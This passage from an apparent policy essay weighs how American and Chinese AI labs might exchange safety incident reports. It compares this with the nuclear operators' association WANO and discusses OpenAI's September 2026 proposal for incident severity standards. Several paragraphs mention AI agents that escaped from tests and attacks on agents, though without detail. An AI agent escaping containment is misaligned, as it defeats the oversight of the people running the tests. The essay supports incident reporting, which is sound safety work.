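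Labs could also contact each other without an intermediary, but Chinese companies may hesitate. In July, Chinese technology firms declined to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reports that observers saw the refusal as a new approach to technology diplomacy. The timing was poor, since Washington was then accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models, and a visit from congressional advisers is very different from a call from an engineer about a leaking agent. Still, the refusal suggests that Chinese companies would want official approval before they put a name on a contact list.

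### What nuclear operators share

Nuclear plant operators from rival blocs have shared embarrassing safety information for decades. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster and before the Cold War ended. Its members include the American, Russian and Chinese companies that run commercial nuclear power plants. When something goes wrong at a plant, the operator reports it so that others can learn from it. Engineers from other members also visit each plant roughly every four years and tell its managers what they are doing badly. WANO keeps those reviews confidential.

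Russian nuclear operators stayed in the World Association of Nuclear Operators after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, whereas the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended Kaspersky's team within weeks. One reason is probably that an accident at one operator's plant harms the others. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut eight of its reactors within months, although nothing had gone wrong at them. AI developers may have a similar interest in each other's safety, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them.

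The comparison also fails because OpenAI and DeepSeek compete for the same customers. Nuclear operators mostly sell electricity in their own regions, so an American company loses nothing when a Chinese plant runs better. A report about a working attack on one AI agent can also be used against others the same day, while a report about a stuck valve doesn't help anyone damage another plant. The nuclear industry itself handles security separately from safety. The World Institute for Nuclear Security was set up in Vienna in 2008 for exchanging good practice on protecting plants and materials from theft and sabotage.

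Nuclear operators are also much easier to count. The world has a little over 400 working power reactors, and governments license all of them. WANO can therefore reach almost everyone who needs a lesson, which no association of AI developers could do while anyone can download open-weight models. But WANO membership has not guaranteed honesty. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when it admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records.

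Of WANO's practices, studying accidents after the event would transfer best to AI labs. An account of how an AI agent escaped from a test, written after the lab has fixed the flaw that allowed it, is more like a nuclear plant's event report than a security warning. Chinese and American labs could exchange such accounts over weeks, which would give lawyers time to read them. Visits to each other's labs would be much harder, because a rival's engineers would see much more than the safety procedures.

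### What OpenAI proposed in September

An exchange of accident reports would need an agreed format. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that countries would agree on severity levels and on how to classify, track and report incidents. The standards would not be licences, and each government would decide whether to write them into law. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, that the standards should cover incidents in pre-release testing as well as those in the real world. That scope would include most of the escapes of 2026.

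A severity scale would make the five forms easier to run. Labs could agree, for instance, to telephone each other within the hour about incidents at the top level and to give those at the lowest level a paragraph in a monthly bulletin. The government channel needs such a scale too.

China's place in the plan is unclear. OpenAI wants the United States to lead, working through CAISI and building on the safety institutes of ten other countries, which Constantin lists as Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. China has a counterpart to these institutes but isn't on the list. But OpenAI also says that the standards should not favour particular countries or business models, and that the work should include consulting developers of open models, a group that includes most of the leading Chinese labs.

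OpenAI had been more explicit in May, when its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters there was a chance to build something global and have countries "including China, potentially participate" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). The article compared the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency, of which China is a member. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* said it was unclear whether the Trump administration would support a Chinese role in setting global guidelines. The day after the September proposal, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that an OpenAI executive saw communication between the two countries as a "starting place".

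OpenAI seems open to Chinese participation but unwilling to make its plan depend on it. That may be sensible, because a Chinese lab could use a published severity scale without joining anything. The lab would be more likely to use a scale that its own engineers had helped to write. Even Zhipu could probably help write one, if invited, under the export exemption for standards work.
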